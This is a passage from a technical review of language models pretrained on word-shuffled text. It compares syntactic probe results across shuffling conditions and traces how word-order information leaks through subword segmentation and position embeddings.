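| Word-shuffled | Sentences with single words permuted | Co-occurrence within sentences, frequency | With natural-order: word order |
| 512-token-window shuffle | Words permuted across several sentences | Co-occurrence within passages, frequency | With word-shuffled: which words share a sentence |
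| Frequency-only | Words drawn by corpus frequency | Frequency | With word-shuffled: co-occurrence |
| Uniform-frequency | Words drawn with equal probability | The vocabulary | With frequency-only: natural word frequencies |
| No-position | Ordinary text, no position embeddings | Co-occurrence within passages, frequency | With natural-order: position embeddings |
| Untrained | None | Nothing | With any other model: pretraining as a whole |

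The natural-order, word-shuffled and frequency-only models are essential. The gap between the first two measures what word order contributes, and the gap between the last two measures what co-occurrence contributes. The frequency-only model is a better lower reference point than an untrained network because it has had the same amount of training on a corpus of the same size.

The frequency-only corpus preserves a little word co-occurrence. Before drawing words, Sinha and colleagues used the spaCy library to find named entities and treated each one as a single word, so the parts of a name such as *United States* stay together and in order. This should matter little for most sentences, but it could help the model with multiword names.

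The 512-token window matches the longest input that RoBERTa accepts. Shuffling words across the whole window keeps them in the same passage but mixes words from different sentences. A model trained on this text can learn that *dog* and *cat* occur in similar passages, but it has much less evidence about which words belong in the same sentence.

Removing the position embeddings is a simple way to make a masked language model ignore word order, but it also prevents the model from making different predictions for different hidden tokens. Training usually hides about 15% of the tokens, or 77 in a full input of 512. Without position embeddings, the hidden tokens have identical inputs, so the network computes the same vector for each and makes the same prediction 77 times. A word-shuffled model can still use position to identify which sentence a hidden word belongs to, and then choose among the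 few words missing from that sentence.

The perplexities fit this account. On held-out Wikipedia text, Sinha and colleagues' no-position model had the highest perplexity of all their pretrained models, including the frequency-only one. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained larger masked models on 128-token inputs. Perplexity was 147.18 without position embeddings and about 4 with them. A probe may therefore do badly on a no-position model because the model learned very little overall. The word-shuffled model is a much better test of what happens without word order.

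Sinha and colleagues report scores from the parser-like probe for only six of their models: the natural-order model, the four shuffled ones and the frequency-only one. They evaluated the rest on language tasks. It would have been useful to probe an untrained model too, since its score would show how much the probe learns from the treebank alone.

### The cost of pretraining, and two cheaper routes

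All the pretrained models in the main set use the RoBERTa-base architecture, which has 125 million parameters. The corpus of books and Wikipedia articles is 16 gigabytes. Each model received 100,000 updates of about 8,000 text sequences each, and each kind of corpus had three training runs with different random seeds. Repeated runs are important because two models that differ only in their seed can give noticeably different probe scores.

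A single run took up to 72 hours on 64 GPUs, or 4,608 GPU-hours. The main set has seven kinds of model, not counting the untrained one, so three runs of each come to up to nearly 97,000 GPU-hours, which few university groups could afford.

The alternative that takes the least compute is to download the models, which Sinha and colleagues released through the Fairseq software repository. In 2026, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* applied structural probes to the word-shuffled model and compared it mainly with BERT-base, which differs from it in more than word order. The released natural-order model is a better comparison because it has the same architecture, corpus and training schedule as the shuffled one. The public RoBERTa-base is not a substitute for the natural-order model, since its developers trained it on 160 gigabytes of text for 500,000 updates.

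Downloaded models also reflect every decision their makers made about the corpus. To test the effect of separated punctuation, fresh permutations or another language, a researcher has to train new models.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, did this on a small scale. They used the released models for their main experiments and trained miniature versions to study the shuffling procedure. They divided RoBERTa's vector sizes by 12, gave each layer one attention head instead of 12, and built a vocabulary of 5,000 subwords. Each miniature model trained on 100,000 sentences from the book corpus for 24 hours on a single GPU, about half a percent of the maximum computing time for a full-size run.

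Savings of this size make it practical to train one model for each variant of the shuffling procedure. Ravishankar and colleagues, for example, used miniature models to compare shuffling before and after subword segmentation. They describe the models as proofs of concept, unsuitable for practical language tasks. Training a miniature model can show that a flaw in the corpus affects what the model learns, but the size of the effect may differ in a full-size model.

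### Continuing to train an existing model

A third approach is to take a model already trained on natural text and train it a little longer on scrambled text. Gauthier and Levy (2019) did this in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, two years before the study by Sinha and colleagues. Their purpose was different, to learn which properties of a language model make its sentence vectors easier to predict from brain scans. The scans came from eight adults who had each read 384 simple sentences, such as "Piranhas have very sharp teeth and are opportunistic carnivores."

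One of their hypotheses concerned syntax, so they needed versions of BERT with less syntactic knowledge. They trained BERT for 250 more steps on text with the words shuffled within sentences or within paragraphs. As a control, they gave other copies the same extra training on ordinary text. Each step used 32 examples, so each copy saw about 8,000 during the extra training.

Gauthier and Levy then checked the effect with a structural probe, trained and tested on the English Web Treebank. The recovered trees became steadily less accurate as training on scrambled text went on, whichever way they had shuffled the words, but remained much more accurate than those recovered from GloVe, a set of static word vectors. In a sample sentence, the probe on GloVe mostly linked identical words or words with related topics, while the probe on the scrambled model was better at guessing which nearby words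 belonged together.

Gauthier and Levy concluded that the extra training had removed much, but not all, of BERT's syntactic information. The models trained on shuffled paragraphs also matched the brain scans better than the original BERT did. They warn against inferring that the brain does not represent syntax, since scans of this kind may be too coarse to detect it.

The remaining accuracy has two possible sources. One is the scrambled text itself. Gauthier and Levy point out that shuffling removes direct evidence of grammar, such as *the table* right after *on*, but leaves indirect evidence. If *ranch*, *rancher* and *dressing* appear in the same sentence, a model can still guess that *ranch*, rather than *rancher*, modifies *dressing*.

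The other source, probably the larger one, is BERT's original pretraining on billions of words of natural text. Eight thousand scrambled examples are unlikely to erase everything the model learned from it. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a trained model loses syntactic information when word order stops being useful. Measuring how much a model would learn without ever seeing natural word order requires pretraining one from scratch.

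### Left-to-right models

The models discussed so far read a whole passage at once. GPT-2, Llama and most other current language models instead predict each token from the tokens before it. Removing their position embeddings does not remove information about word order.

In a left-to-right model, the causal mask prevents each token from using information from later tokens. *Dog* can draw only on *the* in "the dog chased a cat", but on all four other words in "a cat chased the dog". The model's vectors for *dog* in the two sentences therefore differ even without position embeddings, whereas in BERT, which has no causal mask, they would be the same.

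Haviv and colleagues suggest that such a model infers a token's position from the number of tokens before it. Suppose a text opens with a special marker, and one attention head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. The marker receives half of the attention at the second position, a third at the third, and a tenth at the tenth. Later layers could compute the position from this share.

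Their results support the idea that left-to-right models recover position somehow. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on a large English corpus and obtained a perplexity of 13.10 without position embeddings and 13.05 with learned ones. They also trained a classifier to predict each token's position from its vector. In the first layer of the model without position embeddings, the classifier did no better than chance. By the middle layers, it was about as accurate as it was on the model with learned embeddings. It was most accurate near the beginning of a text, as one would expect if the model relied on shares like those above, because a half and a third are easier to tell apart than a 400th and a 401st.

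The models also use this information. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the text before a randomly chosen token, the model's average loss in predicting that token rose from about 4 to about 11. Researchers who want a left-to-right model that hasn't learned natural word order therefore have to scramble its training text.

Several groups have trained left-to-right models on scrambled text to test whether the models can learn "impossible" languages, meaning languages with rules that no human language has. Much of this work uses deterministic shuffles. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) covers nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. In one condition, the number of tokens in a sentence determines its permutation, so all eight-token sentences are rearranged the same way. A model that learned the rule could in principle restore the original order, so such text still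 encodes natural word order. Reused random seeds create a similar problem in the corpus of Sinha and colleagues.

Restoring the order is difficult for a left-to-right model because the permutation depends on the sentence's length, which is unavailable until the sentence ends. *Anything Goes?* (2025) gives this as the likely reason that shuffles based on length led to higher perplexity than shuffles within small windows. Among the windowed shuffles, perplexity fell as the window shrank.

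Larger models do better on deterministic shuffles but not on random ones. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity on shuffled and ordinary text for models of different sizes. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the shuffled text.

| Model | Deterministic shuffle | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +58% | +84% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | +39% | +88% |
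| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +37% | +92% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | +22% | +34% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | +17% | +39% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the persistent gap for random shuffles to the loss of meaning, since a reader who sees "the sun revolves around the earth" cannot tell whether the original was "the earth revolves around the sun". A simpler explanation is also available. Random order is unpredictable by design, so a larger model cannot predict it any better than a small one, and the relative gap can only grow as models improve on ordinary text.

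These results favour a separate random permutation for each sentence when the aim is to remove word order. They also show the drawback of starting from an existing model. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on shuffled sentences, but the models had already learned from enormous amounts of natural text, so a syntactic probe that succeeded on them might be detecting what they learned from that text.

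## Running syntactic probes on models pretrained on scrambled text

Researchers usually probe a model pretrained on scrambled text using sentences in their normal order. Sinha and colleagues took their probing sentences from ordinary treebanks and kept the position embeddings, so the model received each word together with its true position in the sentence. The probe trains on thousands of these sentences with the correct heads marked. It can therefore learn that an English article attaches to a noun shortly after it, even if the language model was never trained on text with articles in their normal positions.

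The word-shuffled model's vectors contain information about word position. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict a word's position from its vector and tested it on words absent from its training data. The regression explained 60% of the variation in position for the word-shuffled model, compared with 68% for the natural-order model and 3% for the no-position model.

A simplified case shows how a parser-like probe can use this information. Suppose that each word's vector is the sum of a part $w$ that identifies the word and a part $p$ that marks its position. The probe scores word $i$ as the head of word $j$ by multiplying their vectors with its matrix $W$, and the product splits into four terms:

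$$(w_i+p_i)^{\top}W(w_j+p_j)=w_i^{\top}Ww_j+p_i^{\top}Wp_j+w_i^{\top}Wp_j+p_i^{\top}Ww_j$$

The term $w_i^{\top}Ww_j$ can give a high score to pairs of words that often link, such as a noun and an article. The term $p_i^{\top}Wp_j$ can do the same for neighbouring positions. Both require only that the pretrained model have distinct vectors for different words and positions. Real vectors are less tidy than this, and a probe with hidden layers can learn more complicated rules, but even a model that has not learned grammar provides a lot of information the probe can use. A high score on a shuffled model therefore means little unless compared with the score of a model that had less to learn from.

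### Accuracy of the parsing probe

Sinha and colleagues used two forms of the parser-like probe, a linear one and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with hidden layers. For each form, they tried 50 random settings and kept the one that did best on development data. They trained and tested the probes on the Penn Treebank (39,832 training sentences) and the English Web Treebank (12,543). The table gives the mean and standard deviation of UAS over three pretraining runs.

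| Pretraining text | Penn, MLP | Penn, linear | Web, MLP | Web, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 86.99 ± 1.49 | 66.47 ± 2.77 | 80.41 ± 0.85 | 66.26 ± 1.59 |
| Runs of four shuffled | 85.62 ± 1.09 | 66.49 ± 2.02 | 78.04 ± 2.06 | 65.61 ± 1.99 |
| Runs of three shuffled | 85.89 ± 1.01 | 66.11 ± 1.68 | 77.80 ± 3.09 | 64.89 ± 2.63 |
| Runs of two shuffled | 84.72 ± 0.55 | 64.69 ± 2.50 | 78.22 ± 0.88 | 64.96 ± 2.32 |
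| Single words shuffled | 79.43 ± 0.96 | 57.20 ± 2.76 | 69.26 ± 6.00 | 56.24 ± 5.05 |
| Frequency-only | 80.07 ± 0.79 | 57.28 ± 1.42 | 74.15 ± 0.93 | 65.69 ± 7.35 |

On the Penn Treebank, the word-shuffled model's 79.43% was no better than the 80.07% (last row) scored by the frequency-only model, whose training text had no meaningful order or co-occurrence between words. The 0.64-point difference is smaller than its standard error, so the two models are tied. On the Web Treebank, the frequency-only model was about five points ahead with the MLP probe, but the three word-shuffled models differed so much from each other that this lead could be chance.

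The score dropped when Sinha and colleagues scrambled the words, but did not drop further when they also removed co-occurrence, leaving only word frequency. This fits poorly with the co-occurrence explanation they favour, which predicts the opposite pattern. They call the frequency-only score surprising, and point to the large overlap between the spreads.

Co-occurrence may still be useful for parsing despite the tie. With almost 40,000 parsed sentences to train on, the probe can learn that articles go with nouns and that *chased* takes an object, so anything the word-shuffled model learned about such pairs may be redundant. A probe trained on a few hundred sentences would have less chance to learn these patterns, and might show a difference that does not appear with the full treebank.

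The gap between the natural-order and word-shuffled models is more certain. With the MLP probe, it is 7.6 points on the Penn Treebank, with a standard error of about one point. Keeping pairs of words together closes at least 70% of the gap in every column of the table, and keeping longer runs together adds little that can be distinguished from the spread in the results. Judging by this probe, the word-shuffled model's main deficit is in knowing which words directly follow each other.

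The linear probe shows the same pattern on the Penn Treebank, but with much lower scores. On the Web Treebank, its frequency-only score nearly equals its natural-order score and varies by more than seven points between runs, so conclusions based on a single run of each model could have differed widely.

### Easier tasks and simpler probes

Sinha and colleagues also tested two easier tasks from the same framework, labelling parts of speech and labelling links. In the second task, the probe receives a correct link and has to name the relation, such as subject or object. These are the accuracies on the Penn Treebank:

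| Pretraining text | Parts of speech, MLP | Parts of speech, linear | Link labels, MLP | Link labels, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 97.07% | 93.10% | 93.96% | 88.35% |
| Single words shuffled | 95.33% | 87.83% | 91.10% | 82.34% |
| Frequency-only | 94.12% | 84.15% | 89.98% | 78.59% |

Here the word-shuffled model outperforms the frequency-only model by one to four points. Co-occurrence plausibly helps because the other words in a sentence are evidence about an ambiguous word's category. *Run* is more likely to be a noun in a sentence that also contains *scored* and *innings*, wherever those words appear. The advantage is larger for the linear probe, which depends more on what the model's representations already encode.

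This result did not carry over to the Web Treebank, where the frequency-only model scored slightly higher than the word-shuffled model with the MLP probe on both tasks, at 89.10% against 88.60% for parts of speech and 84.93% against 83.55% for link labels. The word-shuffled model's scores again varied by more than three points between runs.

One might expect the natural-order model to show its superiority in how easily a simple probe can read its vectors. The Pareto hypervolume of Pimentel and colleagues should detect this, since it rewards a model whose structure is already accessible to probes of low complexity. Sinha and colleagues calculated it for dependency parsing from all their probe runs, and found only small differences:

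| Pretraining text | Penn Treebank | Web Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 0.682 ± 0.01 | 0.528 ± 0.01 |
| Runs of four shuffled | 0.683 ± 0.01 | 0.525 ± 0.00 |
| Runs of three shuffled | 0.689 ± 0.01 | 0.528 ± 0.02 |
| Runs of two shuffled | 0.681 ± 0.01 | 0.529 ± 0.00 |
| Single words shuffled | 0.648 ± 0.01 | 0.489 ± 0.03 |
| Frequency-only | 0.640 ± 0.05 | 0.510 ± 0.01 |

The hypervolume divides the models into the same two groups as UAS does. The natural-order model has no advantage over the models trained on shuffled runs, and the word-shuffled and frequency-only models form the lower-scoring group. Accounting for complexity therefore does not change the conclusion for these models.

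### Why a full parser hides the differences

A more powerful probe is worse at distinguishing the natural-order model from the others. Sinha and colleagues put a state-of-the-art dependency parser on top of each model. On the Penn Treebank, all six models scored between 95.42% and 95.90%, and the natural-order model came last. On the Web Treebank, the scores ranged from 90.47% to 91.18%.

The parser contains recurrent networks that read each sentence in order, so it can learn English word order without the language model. It also compresses the language model's vectors to 100 numbers per word before combining them with its own. Its developers report nearly the same results without BERT. The parser evidently learns most of the task from the treebank, so we can infer almost nothing about the language model from the parser's score.

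In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) propose a general test for this problem. They assign a random output to each word in the vocabulary and train the probe to predict it. A language model cannot have encoded these assignments, so any success must come from the probe's own learning. They call a probe selective if it scores high on the linguistic task and low on the control task.

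For shuffling experiments, a frequency-only model is a more useful control than a random assignment of outputs to words. The frequency-only score includes both how well the probe memorises words and what it learns about word order from thousands of normally ordered sentences. The random assignment measures only the memorisation.

### Probes that classify whole sentences

The parsing probe works on pairs of words. Sinha and colleagues also used ten SentEval tasks, in which a classifier receives one vector for the whole sentence. The tasks come from *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), which provides 100,000 training sentences for each. Some depend on word order much more than others.

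In BigramShift, the probe predicts whether two adjacent words have been swapped, as in "This is my Eve Christmas", an example from *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (2018). In CoordInversion, as *Probing with Noise* (2022) defines it, the probe predicts whether two coordinated clauses have been swapped. In TopConstituents, it predicts which of 20 common sequences of phrases is at the top of the sentence's tree. In TreeDepth, it predicts the tree's maximum depth, from 5 to 12, and in SubjNumber, whether the main subject is singular or plural.

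| Task | Natural order | Runs of two shuffled | Single words shuffled | Frequency-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigramShift | 81.82% | 75.44% | 58.37% | 57.42% |
| CoordInversion | 70.87% | 59.46% | 56.98% | 56.26% |
| TopConstituents | 78.26% | 74.31% | 70.94% | 61.54% |
| TreeDepth | 35.97% | 41.40% | 40.24% | 32.53% |
| SubjNumber | 85.05% | 84.88% | 83.49% | 71.25% |

On BigramShift and CoordInversion, where guessing would give about 50%, the word-shuffled model scores within a point of the frequency-only model. Keeping pairs of words together during shuffling recovers most of the loss on BigramShift, because the training text then shows which words directly follow each other. It hardly helps on CoordInversion, because a clause is usually much longer than two words.

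TreeDepth and SubjNumber show the opposite pattern. Scrambling lowers their scores little or not at all, while removing co-occurrence lowers them by 8 and 12 points. This is the result expected under the co-occurrence explanation. In the SubjNumber example "this vacation would have to be it", *this* and *vacation* are singular in any order, so a classifier that recognises likely subjects can usually identify the subject's number. TopConstituents lies in between, and its score drops at both steps.

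The toolkit classifies TreeDepth as syntactic and CoordInversion as semantic, so its categories are a poor guide to which tasks need word order. A study that reported only the average for the "syntactic" tasks would combine a task on which performance falls sharply under scrambling with one on which it improves.

The improvement on TreeDepth probably has more to do with the choice of layer than with syntax. Sinha and colleagues probed only the final layer, though they mention that earlier work with the same tasks had found BERT's syntactic information mainly in the middle layers. Their natural-order model also did much worse than the word-shuffled one at identifying which words a sentence contains (32% against 64%) and how long it is (79% against 88%). Its final layer seems to have lost information that earlier layers may still hold. Probing every layer and comparing each model's best score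 would be fairer.

### Accuracy by distance between words

Ravishankar and colleagues suspected that shuffled models recover links between neighbouring words about as well as ordinary models do, but fail on longer links. To test this, they grouped the links in the English Web Treebank by length (one, two, three, four, or at least five words) and calculated UAS for each group at every layer of each model.

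They chose a bilinear probe that Hewitt and Liang had used. It applies one matrix directly to the model's vectors. The other probe has separate networks for heads and dependents, which in their view make it behave too much like a parser.

The word-shuffled model's accuracy was consistently closest to the natural-order model's on links between adjacent words. The no-position model's accuracy fell almost linearly as the distance between linked words grew. Some of this decline would be expected even from a model with no information about distance, because long links occur in long sentences, where the probe has more possible heads to choose from.

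Ravishankar and colleagues attribute the word-shuffled model's success with neighbouring words to a bias from pretraining. Shuffling whole words kept the subwords inside each word together, so the model learned to attend to adjacent tokens. But the probe could produce the same pattern without this bias, by learning from the treebank that neighbouring words are often linked. Running the same probe on a model whose pretraining text was shuffled after subword segmentation would help separate the two explanations, because that text would not keep each word's subwords together.

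Distance matters for ordinary models too, as the sentences with added adverbs showed. In the same study, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural probes on one layer each of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Accuracy also fell for links deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, the probe did about as badly as plain distances between the model's raw vectors.

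Diego-Simón and colleagues then tested the probes on 80,000 artificial sentences designed to vary one property at a time. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link the verb to both *mouse* and *cat*, although only *mouse* is its subject. It did better on the inner clause of "The cat that the fox chases moves", where *fox* and *chases* are adjacent, but the raw vectors did equally well there. The researchers name the probe's training data as one likely cause of the errors, since links between neighbouring words heavily outnumber other links in a treebank. Errors may also come from the language models, or from forcing a linear map onto representations that are not linear.

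These weaknesses can inflate a shuffled model's score. Because so many links in a treebank are short, a model that encodes only local information can still get a respectable average.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that probe accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the linked words were. This counts only mildly against the idea that probes need familiar word combinations to succeed, because the researchers measured how well a model could predict each word from everything before it, not how often the two linked words occur together. The probes also did far better overall than a baseline that joins neighbouring words, so proximity alone cannot explain their accuracy in models trained on natural text.

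### Accuracy by grammatical relation

Distance affects some relations more than others. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues calculated the share of correct links for each of 42 grammatical relations in the Penn Treebank. With BERT-base, a structural probe did best on fixed expressions such as "as well as" and on passive auxiliaries, as in "was eaten". It did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between *burned* and *forgot* in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven".

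The typical distance between a relation's two words, the spread of those distances and the variety of words that serve as heads together accounted for 74% of the variation in scores between relations. How common a relation was did not explain the differences. With spread and head variety held constant, doubling the typical distance was associated with a drop of about 17 points. Relations with more varied heads also scored lower, which Vigneaux and colleagues interpret as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. They found the same three effects, at somewhat different strengths, in four other models trained on natural text, including the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

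### A structural probe at chance level

Vigneaux and colleagues then ran the same analysis on the word-shuffled model that Sinha and colleagues had released. UUAS stayed between 0.084 and 0.093 from the embedding layer to the last, compared with a peak of 0.815 for BERT-base. They conclude that the shuffled model does not recover dependency trees at any depth.

A score of 0.093 is what random guessing would produce. A tree on $n$ words has $n-1$ links, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs of words. In a randomly chosen tree, every pair is equally likely to be linked, so the probability of recovering any given link is

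$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{2}{n}$$

For a sentence of 23 words, this is 0.087. Multiplying by the number of links gives $2-2/n$, so a random tree gets just under two links right per sentence on average, however long the sentence is. The development data has 1,700 sentences and 33,686 scored links. Random trees would recover about 3,200 of those links, a UUAS of roughly 0.095.

Chance can also explain the other results for this model. Accuracy was almost the same at all distances, as it would be for random trees, which ignore distance. The ranking of relations inverted. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries fell from near the top to near the bottom, while links between coordinated words overtook links to their conjunction. Vigneaux and colleagues take this as a sign that the highest-scoring relations had relied on a fixed order of adjacent words.

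That idea is reasonable, but rankings at chance level are unreliable. The development data contains only 51 links in fixed expressions. Random guessing would recover about five of them, give or take two, so the relation could rank almost anywhere.

The low score is more puzzling. Hewitt and Manning tested their structural probe on several representations that should not contain syntax. Some use word vectors from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. These vectors come from the layer before ELMo adds any information from the surrounding words.

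| Representation | UUAS |
|---|---|
| ELMo word vectors, without context or position | 26.8% |
| Each word joined to the next | 48.9% |
| Weighted average of the word vectors, favouring nearby words | 51.7% |
| Untrained recurrent network applied to the word vectors | 59.8% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |

A structural probe scored 26.8% on vectors that record only the spelling of each word, almost three times its best score on the word-shuffled model. Yet that model's embedding layer supplies both the word and its position. If the probe can find a quarter of the links from spelling alone, it should not fall to chance on vectors that contain more information.

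The result also conflicts with those of the other probes. When Sinha and colleagues ran a linear parsing probe on their models pretrained on word-shuffled text, it found the right head for 57.2% of words in the same treebank. The structural probe's score ignores the direction of the links, which should, if anything, raise it. A structural probe is stricter, but that does not explain a score so far below that of context-free word vectors.

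A score at chance in every layer may mean that the structure is absent, but a failure in the probe set-up seems more likely here. The code might pair vectors with the wrong words or load the model's weights incorrectly. The probe might also fail to train properly, since Vigneaux and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model even though the scale of the vectors differs between models.

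The study did not include the natural-order model from the same release. Running the same code on that model would show whether the shuffled model or the set-up caused the low score. A UUAS near BERT-base's 0.8 would mean the shuffled model did, while a score of about 0.09 would mean the set-up was at fault. A quicker check would be to train a linear classifier for parts of speech on the vectors already extracted from the shuffled model. It should reach about 88%, as it did for Sinha and colleagues. Until someone has run one of these checks, the score of 0.093 is poor evidence that scrambling removes all syntactic structure.

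### Choosing a probe and reporting its scores

The parser-like probe, in both its linear and MLP forms, is the best starting point because scores are already published for six pretraining conditions. A full parser is unsuitable. The bilinear probe suits a comparison by distance. A structural probe can test the geometry once it has worked on the natural-order model.

Researchers can also stop the probe from learning English word order by training and testing it on shuffled treebank sentences, the kind of input a word-shuffled model was pretrained on. If that model then beats one that learned only word frequencies, the advantage must come from what it learned about which words occur together. Varying the number of sentences used to train the probe would show how quickly it learns what the model lacks.

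When the standard deviation across pretraining runs is about one point, as on the Penn Treebank, each model must be pretrained eight times before a one-point difference equals two standard errors. With three runs, differences of a point or two are best treated as ties. Retraining the probe on a single model takes little compute, but it measures only how much the probe varies, so it cannot reveal a spread like the six points between word-shuffled models on the Web Treebank.

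Scores split by distance and relation are more informative than an average if each is reported with its number of links. The Penn Treebank's development data has 2,780 links between a verb and an ordinary subject but only 15 where a whole clause is the subject. A score of 50% has a standard error of one percentage point in the larger group and 13 in the smaller. Subjects four or more words from their verb are a particularly good test because linking neighbouring words cannot recover any of them. The frequency-only model's score on the same links shows how many the probe can find without help from pretraining.

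## Checking for word-order information that survives scrambling

A word-shuffled model is a fair test of learning without word order only if its training text contains no trace of the original order. Ravishankar and colleagues doubted that the models released by Sinha and colleagues met this condition. They looked for signs of word order in those models, then used miniature models to find out where they came from.

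### Order probes and their limit

They began with two linear probes of the final layer. The first is the position regression described earlier, which worked nearly as well on the word-shuffled model as on the natural-order one. The second takes the vectors of two words from the same sentence and predicts which word comes first, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The sentences came from an English treebank, in their normal order, and had at most 30 tokens. The table shows how often the second probe picked the right word after training on different numbers of examples.

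| Model | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | 81.50% | 81.74% | 80.40% |
| Word-shuffled | 65.96% | 64.98% | 71.82% |
| No-position | 50.41% | 53.35% | 50.22% |

The results support a weaker claim than Ravishankar and colleagues' conclusion that shuffled models contain substantial information about the original word order. Every word entered the model with an embedding that marked its true position, so a model that merely passed this embedding through to its last layer would do well on both tests. If a weighted sum of a vector's numbers gives the word's position, the second probe only has to compute that sum for both words and compare the two results, which requires no information about English.

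The researchers held out two positions when training the second probe. Handling unseen positions requires neighbouring positions to have similar vectors, but that similarity reflects the numbering of positions, not grammar. The no-position model is also a weak control because it has no position embeddings. The frequency-only model would have been better because it has them but was trained on text without meaningful order. If it matched the word-shuffled model, these probes would provide no evidence about surviving word order.

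The position embeddings are better evidence, because a researcher can examine them without running any sentence through the model. If scrambling made all positions interchangeable, the embedding for position 7 should be no more similar to the embedding for position 8 than to the one for position 50. Ravishankar and colleagues calculated the correlation between the embeddings for each pair of positions. In the shuffled models, nearby positions had similar embeddings, much as in ordinary models.

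Part of this pattern may be harmless, because an input of 512 tokens usually holds several sentences, so nearby positions tend to belong to the same sentence even after shuffling. The miniature models help identify other causes.

### Pieces of words that stay together

Shuffling words before subword segmentation, as Sinha and colleagues did, causes the clearest leak of word-order information. *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-2's tokenizer splits *bookshelf* into *books*, *he* and *lf*. The table shows how each procedure changes a sentence containing this word. Hyphens mark pieces that continue a word.

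| | Shuffle, then segment | Segment, then shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Original | they clean his messy bookshelf | they clean his messy bookshelf |
| After the first step | clean bookshelf messy they his | they clean his messy books -he -lf |
| After the second step | clean books -he -lf messy they his | -he his -lf they messy clean books |

Suppose training hides *-he*. In the left-hand version, the tokens on either side nearly determine the missing token. In the right-hand version, *books* and *-lf* are still in the sentence, but their positions don't help predict it. A model trained on the first kind of text therefore benefits from attending to adjacent positions. It can continue to do so on natural sentences, where adjacent words are often grammatically linked.

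Ravishankar and colleagues trained one miniature model on text shuffled before segmentation and another on text shuffled after it. The correlations between position embeddings formed regular bands only in the first model, and the full-size shuffled models had similar bands. The researchers also measured, for every attention head, how far each token was from the token it attended to most. Attention in the full-size word-shuffled model tended to go to adjacent tokens even in the first layer, while attention in the no-position model was spread more evenly. The two miniature models differed in much the same way.

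Another of their experiments suggests that models learn to use positions during pretraining. They added new position embeddings to the no-position model just before fine-tuning it on five language tasks. Its score improved on only one task, and adding random noise instead of the embeddings also slightly improved that score.

The size of this leak depends on how often the tokenizer splits words. *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.11 subwords per word in English and 1.43 in Finnish, using a vocabulary of 16,000 subwords. About 10% of neighbouring token pairs in English therefore lie inside a word, compared with about 30% in Finnish. The miniature models had a vocabulary of only 5,000 subwords and must have split more words, so the leak is probably larger in them than it would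 be with a bigger vocabulary.

Shuffling after segmentation removes the leak but also breaks up words, so Martins and colleagues prefer to shuffle whole words. They trained left-to-right models on ten European languages and measured surprisal, the average negative log-probability that a model gives each token. Shuffling subwords led to higher surprisal than shuffling words, especially in Czech, Latvian, Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish, whose words tend to be split into more pieces. Some of the damage from shuffling subwords probably comes from breaking up words.

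A vocabulary with one token per word would avoid both problems, though rare words would have to share a placeholder. A researcher who needs subwords can train one model with each procedure and compare the two models' probe scores. If the scores are close, the choice of procedure matters little.

### Word pairs that survive by chance

Ravishankar and colleagues also note that shuffling a short sentence often leaves original neighbours side by side. They counted the surviving pairs of subwords in 50,000 sentences and found a significant number, especially when they shuffled words before segmentation. Split words account for some of the extra pairs, because shuffling whole words keeps their pieces together, and a pair such as *books -he* counts as surviving.

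The word pairs that survive scrambling are less informative than their number suggests. If every order of a sentence's words is equally likely, "thank you" and "you thank" appear equally often, so a model can't learn from the scrambled text which one is English. It can learn that the two words often appear together in short sentences, but that is information about co-occurrence rather than word order.

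Sinha and colleagues' rule that no word may stay in its place upsets this balance. A two-word sentence then has only one possible order, so "thank you" always becomes "you thank". A three-word sentence has two. "Dogs chase cats" becomes either "chase cats dogs" or "cats dogs chase", and both keep one pair of adjacent words intact. Each original pair survives half the time, compared with a third in an unrestricted shuffle, and never appears reversed.

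The imbalance shrinks quickly as sentences get longer. Across the nine permitted orders of a four-word sentence, adjacent pairs from the original appear eight times in their original order and seven times reversed. The imbalance could still matter in a corpus with a lot of dialogue, such as novels or film subtitles, where many sentences are very short.

The remedy is to choose from all possible orders, including those that leave some words in place. Rejecting orders that keep original neighbours together would leave a clue to the original order, because those pairs would never appear side by side. A researcher can check the result by counting, for each sentence length, how often original neighbours appear side by side in their original order and how often in reverse. The two counts should be equal apart from random variation.

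### Sentence length and word frequency

Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled after segmentation, the position embeddings of their miniature model were still correlated. They suspected that this was because sentence length is linked to vocabulary. Some words occur mostly in short set phrases such as "thank you", and genres differ in both vocabulary and sentence length.

Suppose that half the sentences in a corpus have five tokens and half have twenty, and that each sentence is a separate input. *Thank* appears once in a tenth of the short sentences and never in a long one. After a perfectly random shuffle of each sentence, *thank* makes up 1% of the tokens at each of the first five positions and none of the tokens after that. Position is therefore a clue to sentence length, and so to which words are likely.

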